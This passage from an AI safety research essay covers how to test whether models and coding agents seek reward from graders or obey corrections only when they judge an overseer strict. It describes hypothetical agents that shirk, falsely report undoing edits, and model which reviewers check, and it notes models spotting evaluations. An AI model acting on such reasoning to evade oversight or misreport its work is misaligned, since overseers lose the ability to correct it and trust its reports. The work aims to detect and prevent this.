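The researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to favor a known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three, and the grader-pleasing copy had a grader gap of 81 points against users. On the other three sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing copy leaned slightly toward the grader. The ordinary model leaned further toward the grader, so training had moved the copy toward users on every set, but not always enough to overcome its starting point. A grader gap is therefore more informative for comparing two versions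 of a model than for judging one version alone.

Each reported rate comes from a single trained copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, but any two of the five document collections shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent repeats would probably vary more. The evidence about o3 also comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers had to revise the documents and the training many times before models reliably acted on their new beliefs. With an unfamiliar model, they couldn't tell whether a gap of zero meant that the model was indifferent to graders or that the documents hadn't worked.

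### Stating the preference in the prompt

Describing the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less effort and can reveal reward-seeking. When a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, it answered 4 because a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

But the prompt-based gaps didn't rank the checkpoints in the same order as the documents had. The early checkpoint had larger gaps when the preference was in the system or developer instructions, but the results were mixed when it was in the user's message. The newer GPT-5.5 was also unstable. With the preference in the user's message, its gaps were 19 and 40 points toward the grader, but after the researchers added a short label hinting at a hidden purpose, they were 9 and 5 points away from the grader. In one case, the model's output questioned whether the stated preference was a trap.

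Højmark and colleagues think that models recognize such prompts as tests and respond to what they believe the tester wants. Their argument is partly circular, since they distrust the prompt-based ranking in part because they expected reward-seeking to rise with training. The late checkpoint was also worse at following ordinary instructions, which would shrink its gaps regardless of its attitude to graders. Still, the measurement is hard to trust because its sign changes when one line of the prompt changes.

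### Testing the coding agent under different reviewers

These experiments changed what a grader rewards. A test for overseer randomization has to change who is overseeing the agent and measure whether it still accepts correction. By the earlier criterion, *A(k)*, the probability that a legitimate correction takes effect, should be close to 1 for every overseer type *k*. The difference between types is

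overseer gap = A(strict) − A(lenient)

As before, the reviewer's login stays the same in every test, and the order counts as obeyed only if the edit is gone.

The basic test is to have each type of reviewer issue the same correction. The company saves an episode just after the agent has made the unrequested edit, and makes several copies. In each copy, a different type of reviewer comments on the work and then orders the agent to undo the edit, with the order worded identically every time. The company learns little from this test if the agent has no reason to shirk, so the edit should be one that the agent would gain something by keeping, such as one that makes the program start faster.

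A cue swap changes only the signs of the reviewer's type and keeps the task the same. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attaches descriptive labels to two responses that an AI judge has to compare, then swaps the labels without changing the responses or the format. The company could similarly write a lenient and a strict version of each reviewer comment and run every episode with each version.

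The agent might react to any change of wording, though. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and an AI model gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. The model also gave a different answer to 14.1% when the researchers only paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure alone doesn't show sensitivity to gender. A leniency swap needs the same comparison, with a paraphrase that changes about as many words but leaves the reviewer just as lenient.

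The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose that replacing strict comments with lenient ones changes the agent's response in 14 of 100 episodes, from obeying to disobeying in 12 and the other way in two. A paraphrase also changes the response in 14 episodes, but seven go each way. Only the lenient comments lower the rate of obedience, by 10 percentage points. Yang and colleagues use regression to find the direction of an effect. They also recommend comparing the probabilities of the answers, because a probability can shift without changing the answer. The company could estimate the probability of obeying by running each episode many times.

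A swap can still miss the cue that the agent uses. For example, the agent might ignore friendly wording but notice that a reviewer never asks for test results. Changing the reviewer partway through an episode is a better test of whether the agent keeps track of such habits. In the earlier example, lenient reviewers ask for test results in 30% of rounds and strict ones in 70%, and the agent gains by shirking when the odds of leniency are above 4 to 1. Each round without a request multiplies those odds by 7/3, and each request divides them by 7/3.

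If half of reviewers are lenient, the odds that the current one is lenient are about 5.4 to 1 after two quiet rounds, so a single request from a new, strict reviewer should make the agent obey again. After four quiet rounds, the odds are about 30 to 1, and it should take three requests. This assumes that nobody announces the change and that the agent doesn't expect one. A delay that grows with the length of the lenient period would be good evidence that the agent builds up an estimate of its reviewer. But an agent that judges reviewers only by their latest message would show no such delay, even though its compliance could still depend on who it thinks is reviewing.

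The messages mustn't reveal the switch in other ways. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) gives agents several groups of tools without revealing which group is reliable, and automatically scans its prompts for words that might give the answer away. A company could scan its reviewers' messages in the same way.

Erasing the feedback history resembles the memory reset in the robot hand experiments. Just before the order, the company deletes the reviewer's earlier comments but keeps the code and the task description. An agent that was about to defy a lenient reviewer then no longer has evidence that the reviewer is lenient, and if strict and lenient reviewers are equally common, it should go back to obeying. The deletion might also remove information about the task or leave an obvious gap in the conversation, so the company should also try replacing the comments with neutral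 ones of similar length. The test fails if the agent has recorded its opinion of the reviewer in its own notes and the company leaves those notes in place.

The company can also tell the agent outright whether a reviewer rechecks every order or none. If an agent that has obeyed everyone so far defies a reviewer once it knows that nobody will check, it had obeyed only because it couldn't tell which reviewers would check. This test is the most likely to look staged, as GPT-5.5's reaction suggests, so obedience is weak evidence that the agent ignores who is overseeing it. Defiance is more informative, although the agent might take being told this as a hint that the company doesn't care about the order.

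The table gives the results to expect from each of the four things the coding agent could have learned:

| Test | Ignoring the reviewer | Tailored service | Conditional compliance | Unused identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same correction under each type | Obeys all equally | Obeys all equally, with different explanations | Obeys lenient reviewers less | Obeys all equally |
| Swap the cues | No more change than after a paraphrase | Explanations change but obedience doesn't | Obedience changes with the cues | No more change than after a paraphrase |
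| Change the reviewer mid-episode | No change | Explanations adjust as new comments arrive | Disobeys until comments reveal the strict reviewer | No change |
| Erase the feedback history | No change | Explanations return to a general style | Treats the reviewer as unknown | No change |
| State the type outright | No change, unless the agent had only lacked the information | Explanations adjust at once | Obedience adjusts at once, unless the agent suspects a test | No change |
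| Probe for the type | Near chance | Succeeds | Usually succeeds | Succeeds |

The table includes a probe to distinguish an agent that ignores who the reviewer is from one that identifies the reviewer but doesn't use that information. The company should score explanations and obedience separately, because an agent can both tailor its explanations to the reviewer and obey only under some reviewers. It should also check that *A(k)* itself is high.

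### Changing beliefs about reviewers through documents

Document training could remove the need for cues in the conversation. Suppose the company has two review teams, North and South. One copy of the agent learns from documents that North rechecks every order and South never does, and the other copy learns the reverse. Both copies then receive the same order from North. The overseer gap becomes

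P(obeys North | only North rechecks) − P(obeys North | only South rechecks)

If the agent obeys 95% of the time when it believes North rechecks and 60% when it believes North doesn't, the gap is 35 percentage points.

The documents should describe both teams. If an agent read only that North rechecks its orders, it might conclude that the whole company cares about follow-up, and obey South more too. Højmark and colleagues set two authorities against each other for the same reason.

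The company should also ask each copy which team rechecks its orders, because a belief that the agent doesn't recall is unlikely to affect its behavior. In one experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the leadership-pleasing model correctly stated the EU's preference only 27% of the time after reading about both authorities, but essentially every time after reading only the documents about the EU. The documents were clear enough, but the competing belief interfered with the model's recall.

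*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests writing the belief into the start of the model's reasoning and letting the model continue, which takes less effort. The method wouldn't work well for a model that acts on beliefs without writing them down.

### The missing experiment

A company could run these tests on any agent, but they wouldn't show whether randomized training had caused the result. To find that out, researchers would need to train three matched versions of one language model on the same coding tasks, for the same number of episodes and with the same algorithm. The predictions in the table use the rewards from the earlier worked example, where complying earns 1 point and shirking earns 1.25 from a lenient reviewer and nothing from a strict one.

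| Version | Reviewers in training | Opening message | Best policy's obedience to strict reviewers | Best policy's obedience to lenient reviewers | Overseer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | Always the same strict reviewer | The same neutral text | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Randomized, visible cues | Half strict, half lenient | Matches the type 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Randomized, no cues | Half strict, half lenient | The same neutral text | 100% | 100% | 0 |

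The two randomized versions have the same reviewers and reward rules, so a difference between them would show what the cues add. The version with one overseer has less variety, but it also has different incentives, because a strict reviewer never rewards shirking. Researchers could separate these effects by training another version under a single reviewer who gives 0.625 points for shirking, the average of what strict and lenient reviewers give.

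Researchers should measure the overseer gap before and after this training. Suppose the gap rises from 5 to 45 points in the version with visible cues, and from 5 to 8 in the version with one overseer. Randomization with cues would then account for 37 points of the 40-point rise.

All the versions, including the one that never saw cues in training, would face the same held-out reviewers, whose comments reveal their type. If the version trained without cues shows a gap above zero, the gap probably comes from what it learned about people before this training. As in the probe tests, these reviewers should show leniency in ways that never appeared in training, and some should combine familiar traits in new ways.

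If obedience is near 90%, the gap measured with 300 orders for each type of reviewer would be uncertain by about 5 points either way. More orders would reduce that uncertainty, but not the kind of chance variation between training runs that Lange and Sprekeler found. Researchers should therefore train several copies of each version and compare the copies' gaps.

They should also count how often each version shirks during training. If it almost never does, equal obedience afterwards shows only that the agent didn't discover the extra reward. If visible cues do produce a gap in obedience, they could train another version with audits that make complying earn the most reward under every reviewer, and test whether the gap closes.

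### When the agent suspects that the cues are staged

All these tests can fail if the agent suspects that a careless reviewer is part of a test. Suppose an agent always obeys when it suspects a test, but otherwise obeys strict reviewers 95% of the time and lenient ones 55% of the time. If it suspects a test in three-quarters of the episodes, the company will measure obedience rates of about 99% and 89%, a gap of 10 points instead of 40. Lenient comments may also look more artificial than strict ones. If the agent suspects nine in ten of the lenient reviewers and none of the strict ones, it will obey both about 95% of the time, and the gap will almost disappear.

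Researchers can search the agent's reasoning for signs of suspicion. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, one model never referred to a benchmark, test or experiment in 35,095 pieces of reasoning, and another did so in 37 of 44,240. Højmark and colleagues scanned about 80,000 samples from models trained on their documents, and found one in which the model considered that its new belief might be fake. Such searches find only the doubts a model writes down. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether document training will keep working on more capable models, which might notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

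Staging less would probably work better. The company could assign real reviewers to real tasks at random and have some of them order the agent to undo a harmless edit. The reviewers' own habits would then provide the cues, and the agent would have little artificial to notice. Real reviewers are harder to control, however. A careless reviewer might also give a vague order, which the agent might misunderstand and so fail to carry out. The company could prevent this by giving all the reviewers the same wording for the order and letting them write the rest of their comments themselves. If the overseer gap was then larger than in the staged tests, the agent had probably been recognizing those tests.

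## Unfamiliar overseers mistaken for lenient ones

A company that trained its coding agent under lenient and strict reviewers will eventually hire a reviewer who resembles neither group. If the agent has learned to sort reviewers into those two types, it has to classify the new reviewer as one or the other. It may mistake a strict reviewer for a lenient one and disobey her.

### A reviewer who fits neither type

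Suppose the new reviewer reruns the tests herself, so she never asks the agent for test results, and her comments are short and friendly. She is as strict as any reviewer from training but shows few of the usual signs. Lenient training reviewers would give the cues she gives with probability 0.2, and strict ones with probability 0.02. If the agent considers the two types equally likely at the start, its posterior probability that she is lenient is

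(0.5 · 0.2) / (0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.02) = 0.91

Neither type fits the unfamiliar overseer well, but Bayes' rule compares the types only with each other, so the agent would be just as sure that she is lenient if the likelihoods were 0.002 and 0.0002. With the payoffs used earlier, shirking has the higher expected score when the probability that she is lenient is above 0.8. The agent therefore leaves the edit in place and falsely reports that it has undone it. It expects about 1.14 points for this but gets none.

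Now give the agent a third type, "unknown", with a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.5, and split the remaining prior equally between lenient and strict. The probability of leniency becomes

(0.45 · 0.2) / (0.45 · 0.2 + 0.45 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 0.5) = 0.60

The rest is 34% for "unknown" and 6% for strict. If the agent treats unknown overseers as strict, shirking earns only about 0.76 points on average, so it complies. If it treated them as lenient, it would see a 94% chance that shirking is rewarded, and it would shirk. It complies as long as it thinks fewer than about 58% of unknown overseers would reward shirking.

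The two agents diverge as the reviewer keeps behaving the same way. The table assumes that further cues have the same likelihoods and are independent given the type.

| Cues so far | Leniency, with two types | Leniency, with an unknown type | Probability of "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 91% | 60% | 34% |
| Two | 99% | 42% | 58% |
| Three | 99.9% | 22% | 78% |

With only two types, the agent grows more certain of leniency as the reviewer becomes less like a typical lenient one.

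Researchers who study agents that model other agents have long known about this problem. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) explains that posteriors measure how likely the candidate models are relative to each other, and generally can't show whether any of them is correct. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019) therefore tests whether a hypothesized behavior could have produced an agent's actions. A low likelihood isn't enough to reject the hypothesis, since any particular long message is improbable, so the test has to compare the actions with what an agent with that behavior would usually do.

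The policy with the highest average reward acts as if it had computed a posterior over its training overseers, even though a neural network has no explicit list of overseer types. Training never penalizes how that policy behaves with any other overseer. Language models may already fit unfamiliar overseers into familiar categories. For example, GPT-5 attributed METR's evaluation to Redwood Research, though it may only have been using the name loosely.

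### How many overseers to include

The number of possibilities a network trains on can affect whether it chooses among them or learns something more general. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict a weighted sum of eight numbers, plus some noise. The weights were hidden, and the network had to work them out from up to 16 examples in each sequence. Each set of weights was a task, and the researchers varied the number of tasks in the training pool.

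They compared the networks with two ideal strategies. One computes a posterior over only the tasks in the pool. The other, ridge regression, allows for any weights. Suppose each task has a single weight, the pool contains the weights 0 and 1, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and a new task has a weight of 2. After one example with an input of 1 and an output of 2, the first strategy assigns a 99.8% probability to a weight of 1. Ridge regression estimates 1.6, and reaches 1.88 after four such examples.

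Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the strategy limited to the pool, doing very well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved toward ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training on the same pool made the networks less like ridge regression, but above it, more training made them more like it, even though choosing from the pool would have fit the training data better.

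The threshold only about doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of weights in a task, from 8 to 16 to 32. If overseers worked the same way, a developer would need many more of them as the number of traits grew, but wouldn't need every combination. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

Later work casts doubt on whether the general strategy lasts. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly toward choosing among them. They explain this as a contest between fit and simplicity. In their model, the log-odds that a network relies on known tasks are

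γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − C

Here *N* is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the known tasks fit the training data, and *C* is the penalty for the extra complexity of storing them. The constants α and γ come from fitting the model to the networks' behavior. The general strategy dominates early because it is simpler, but with more training the better fit can outweigh the penalty. The time this takes grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and it might never happen if the two strategies give nearly the same predictions. Larger networks relied more on known tasks.

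Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers to predict sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains, a network learned to recognize which chain it was seeing. With more, it first learned a strategy that worked on any chain, then eventually switched to recognizing individual chains if there were fewer than an estimated 7,000. The upper threshold is an extrapolation, because the researchers couldn't train for long enough to observe it directly. Near the lower threshold, networks that differed only in their starting weights varied in which approach they learned first.

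Recognition needs less evidence than the general strategy to predict well, which matters when reviews are short. Networks that used recognition acted on the chain they recognized. When Gibson and colleagues transplanted the internal summary of one chain into a network that was reading another, the network predicted according to the transplanted chain. When they supplied the chain's true identity during training, the lower threshold rose about tenfold. This is a reason not to label overseers during training, as is the effect Weis and colleagues saw when they told game-playing agents who their opponents were.

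More variety can also make a learner less accurate on its training tasks if the amount of training stays the same. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the total number of training prompts fixed. This narrowed the gap between familiar and new tasks for both kinds of learner it tested, but one of them, a kernel learner, also became less accurate on the training tasks.

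These experiments favor training with many overseers, but their thresholds can't be converted into a number of reviewers, because the tasks were simple and the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. The general solution may also be less desirable with overseers than with arithmetic. An agent that can judge any reviewer's strictness won't mistake a strict new reviewer for a lenient one, but it will also recognize new lenient reviewers more reliably and shirk with them. Adding more types of reviewer to training makes the mistake less likely, but the agent is still rewarded for complying only when the reviewer is strict.

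### Which overseers to include

Having many overseers helps little if they all share the same misleading feature. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order, which changed from episode to episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow this partner and remember the route.

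The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent that followed the anti-expert received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake and explore for itself.

The agent's training was varied. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, lists automatic domain randomization among the ingredients it needed, along with memory and a partner that sometimes dropped out. But whenever a partner was present in training, it visited the spheres in the right order. Following the partner and finding the right spheres therefore earned the same reward, and adding more expert partners wouldn't have separated them. Because the agent had trained with only one kind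 of partner, this case doesn't show an agent confusing two known types, but it does show that an agent can continue a trained response while clear evidence against that response accumulates.

For the coding agent, the most useful additions are reviewers whose style poorly predicts their strictness. The company could include strict reviewers who write short, friendly comments and lenient ones who ask for test results but never read them. Even with many strict reviewers, the agent can learn that friendly reviewers don't check its work if all the strict ones sound strict.

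Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments suggests that a modest amount of the right variety in training can be enough. Agents in a small grid world collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes, the length used in the test.

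### Taking a lenient overseer for a strict one

If the agent mistakes a lenient reviewer for a strict one and complies, it earns 1 point instead of 1.25, a loss of 0.25. It loses a full point, four times as much, if it shirks with a strict reviewer it took for a lenient one. Shirking therefore earns more on average only when the reviewer is more than four times as likely to be lenient as strict, which gives the threshold of 0.8.

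The difference is even larger for the company, because it loses no control over the agent when the agent wrongly assumes an overseer is strict. The company would prefer that the agent never shirk, however confident the agent is that the overseer is lenient, so even a perfectly calibrated agent takes risks that the company wouldn't.

But the harmless error, mistaking a lenient reviewer for a strict one, can hide a problem. An agent that takes every unfamiliar reviewer for a strict one will obey all the new reviewers in a company's test, including the lenient ones, so it may appear to ignore who is reviewing it. It would still shirk with a lenient reviewer of a kind it knew from training. If the agent instead mistakes a strict reviewer for a lenient one, the reviewer may catch its false report and alert the company.

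Overestimating a reviewer's strictness can also make the agent less helpful. It might spend hours documenting checks that nobody will read, or write terse notes for someone who needed a fuller explanation. The agent should therefore assume the reviewer is strict when it comes to obeying corrections, but it can still ask how much detail the reviewer wants.

### Broader training

The obvious remedy is to train with a wider range of overseers, and Shah and colleagues mention a similar proposal for the agent that followed the anti-expert. But it is hard to know in advance which kinds of variety will matter. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), which covers agents that must cooperate without prior coordination, calls generalizing to new teammates a crucial open problem. It recommends training with diverse teammates but says researchers must still define which teammates an agent should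 be able to work with.

Training an agent on varied tasks doesn't replace training it with varied people. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, two agents had to meet at the same goal. Agents trained with copies of themselves across many goal locations coped well with new locations but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. An agent trained on thousands of different bugs but with only three reviewers may have a similar weakness.

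### An explicit unknown class

An unknown type helps only if the newcomer's behavior is likely enough under that type. The worked example set this likelihood at 0.5, but unfamiliar overseers could behave in many ways, so the probability that one of them would give these particular cues may be much lower. At 0.05, the probability of leniency would be 87% and the agent would shirk. The likelihood must be above 0.135 to keep the probability of leniency below 80%.

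Testing each type statistically avoids having to choose this number. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, describe a test that an agent can run during an interaction, and report high accuracy with little computation. But such a test may need more evidence than a code review provides. In an earlier example, lenient reviewers asked for test results in 30% of rounds and strict ones in 70%, while the new reviewer never asks. An agent that knows only these two types will shirk after two rounds without a request. A test that rejects a type when its probability of going that long without a request is below 5% needs nine rounds to reject the lenient type.

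A developer also can't simply add a new type of reviewer to a trained network, but it could fill a tenth of the training episodes with simulated reviewers who have random combinations of habits and always check. The agent would then earn more reward by complying whenever a reviewer seemed odd. This should work for newcomers who resemble the odd reviewers more than the ordinary lenient ones, but the friendly reviewer who runs her own tests might resemble the lenient ones more.

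Another option is to train several copies of the agent and have the system obey the order whenever the copies disagree about obeying it. Shah and colleagues discuss a general version, in which the system keeps several solutions that fit the training data and defers to humans where those solutions conflict. They warn that requiring unanimity can make a system too cautious. That matters less here, because caution only means undoing the edit. The greater risk is that copies trained with the same reviewers all make the same mistake.

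### Strict defaults

Making lenient overseers rarer in training lowers the agent's prior for leniency, but evidence can quickly overcome it. The new reviewer's first cue multiplies the odds of leniency by ten. The posterior stays below 80% after that cue only if the prior was below about 29%, and after a second such cue only if the prior was below about 4%.

A prior can still have lasting effects. Albrecht and colleagues tested ten ways of setting an agent's prior across 78 simple two-player games. The agent had to work out which of ten types its opponent was, with the true type always among them, and it often did so within three to five rounds. Yet the prior affected long-run payoffs, because the agent's first moves changed how its opponent behaved afterwards. Similarly, a coding agent that starts out expecting a strict reviewer might avoid an early false report that would make the reviewer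 distrust it for months.

A rule to treat every unidentified overseer as strict is more robust than a low prior on leniency, because repeated friendly comments don't weaken it. The agent must still recognize that it hasn't identified the overseer, so the problems with the unknown class return. The rule should also apply only to people whose login gives them authority.

It would be safer still if the AI's obedience didn't depend on how it classified its overseer. Albrecht and colleagues work out conditions under which an agent can still complete its task optimally when the types it uses to model other agents are inaccurate. For corrections, it is enough that complying earns the most reward under every type of overseer, including types absent from training. Audits could achieve this, provided they cover new reviewers from their first day.

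### Tests with held-out overseers

Held-out overseers can show whether these remedies worked, if they differ from the training overseers in the right ways. To test their cooking agent CooT, Wang and colleagues measured how similarly the available partners behaved and used a sampling method that favors a varied set. The company could do the same with reviewers, and add some whose style suggests the wrong level of strictness. It should also test the agent with familiar lenient reviewers, to catch one that obeys strangers only because it assumes they are strict.

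The number of different reviewers limits what the company can conclude. If the agent obeys all of 20 randomly chosen new reviewers, the share of such reviewers it would disobey could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Having each of the 20 give another hundred orders would hardly lower that figure. The figure also applies only to reviewers from the same source, not to a contractor with different habits.

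The company should repeat the test as training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues and Gibson and colleagues both saw networks handle new tasks well at first but later rely on the tasks they had trained on, while their fit to the training data kept improving. A coding agent could similarly pass the test with unfamiliar reviewers halfway through training and fail it at the end, without its reward showing the change.
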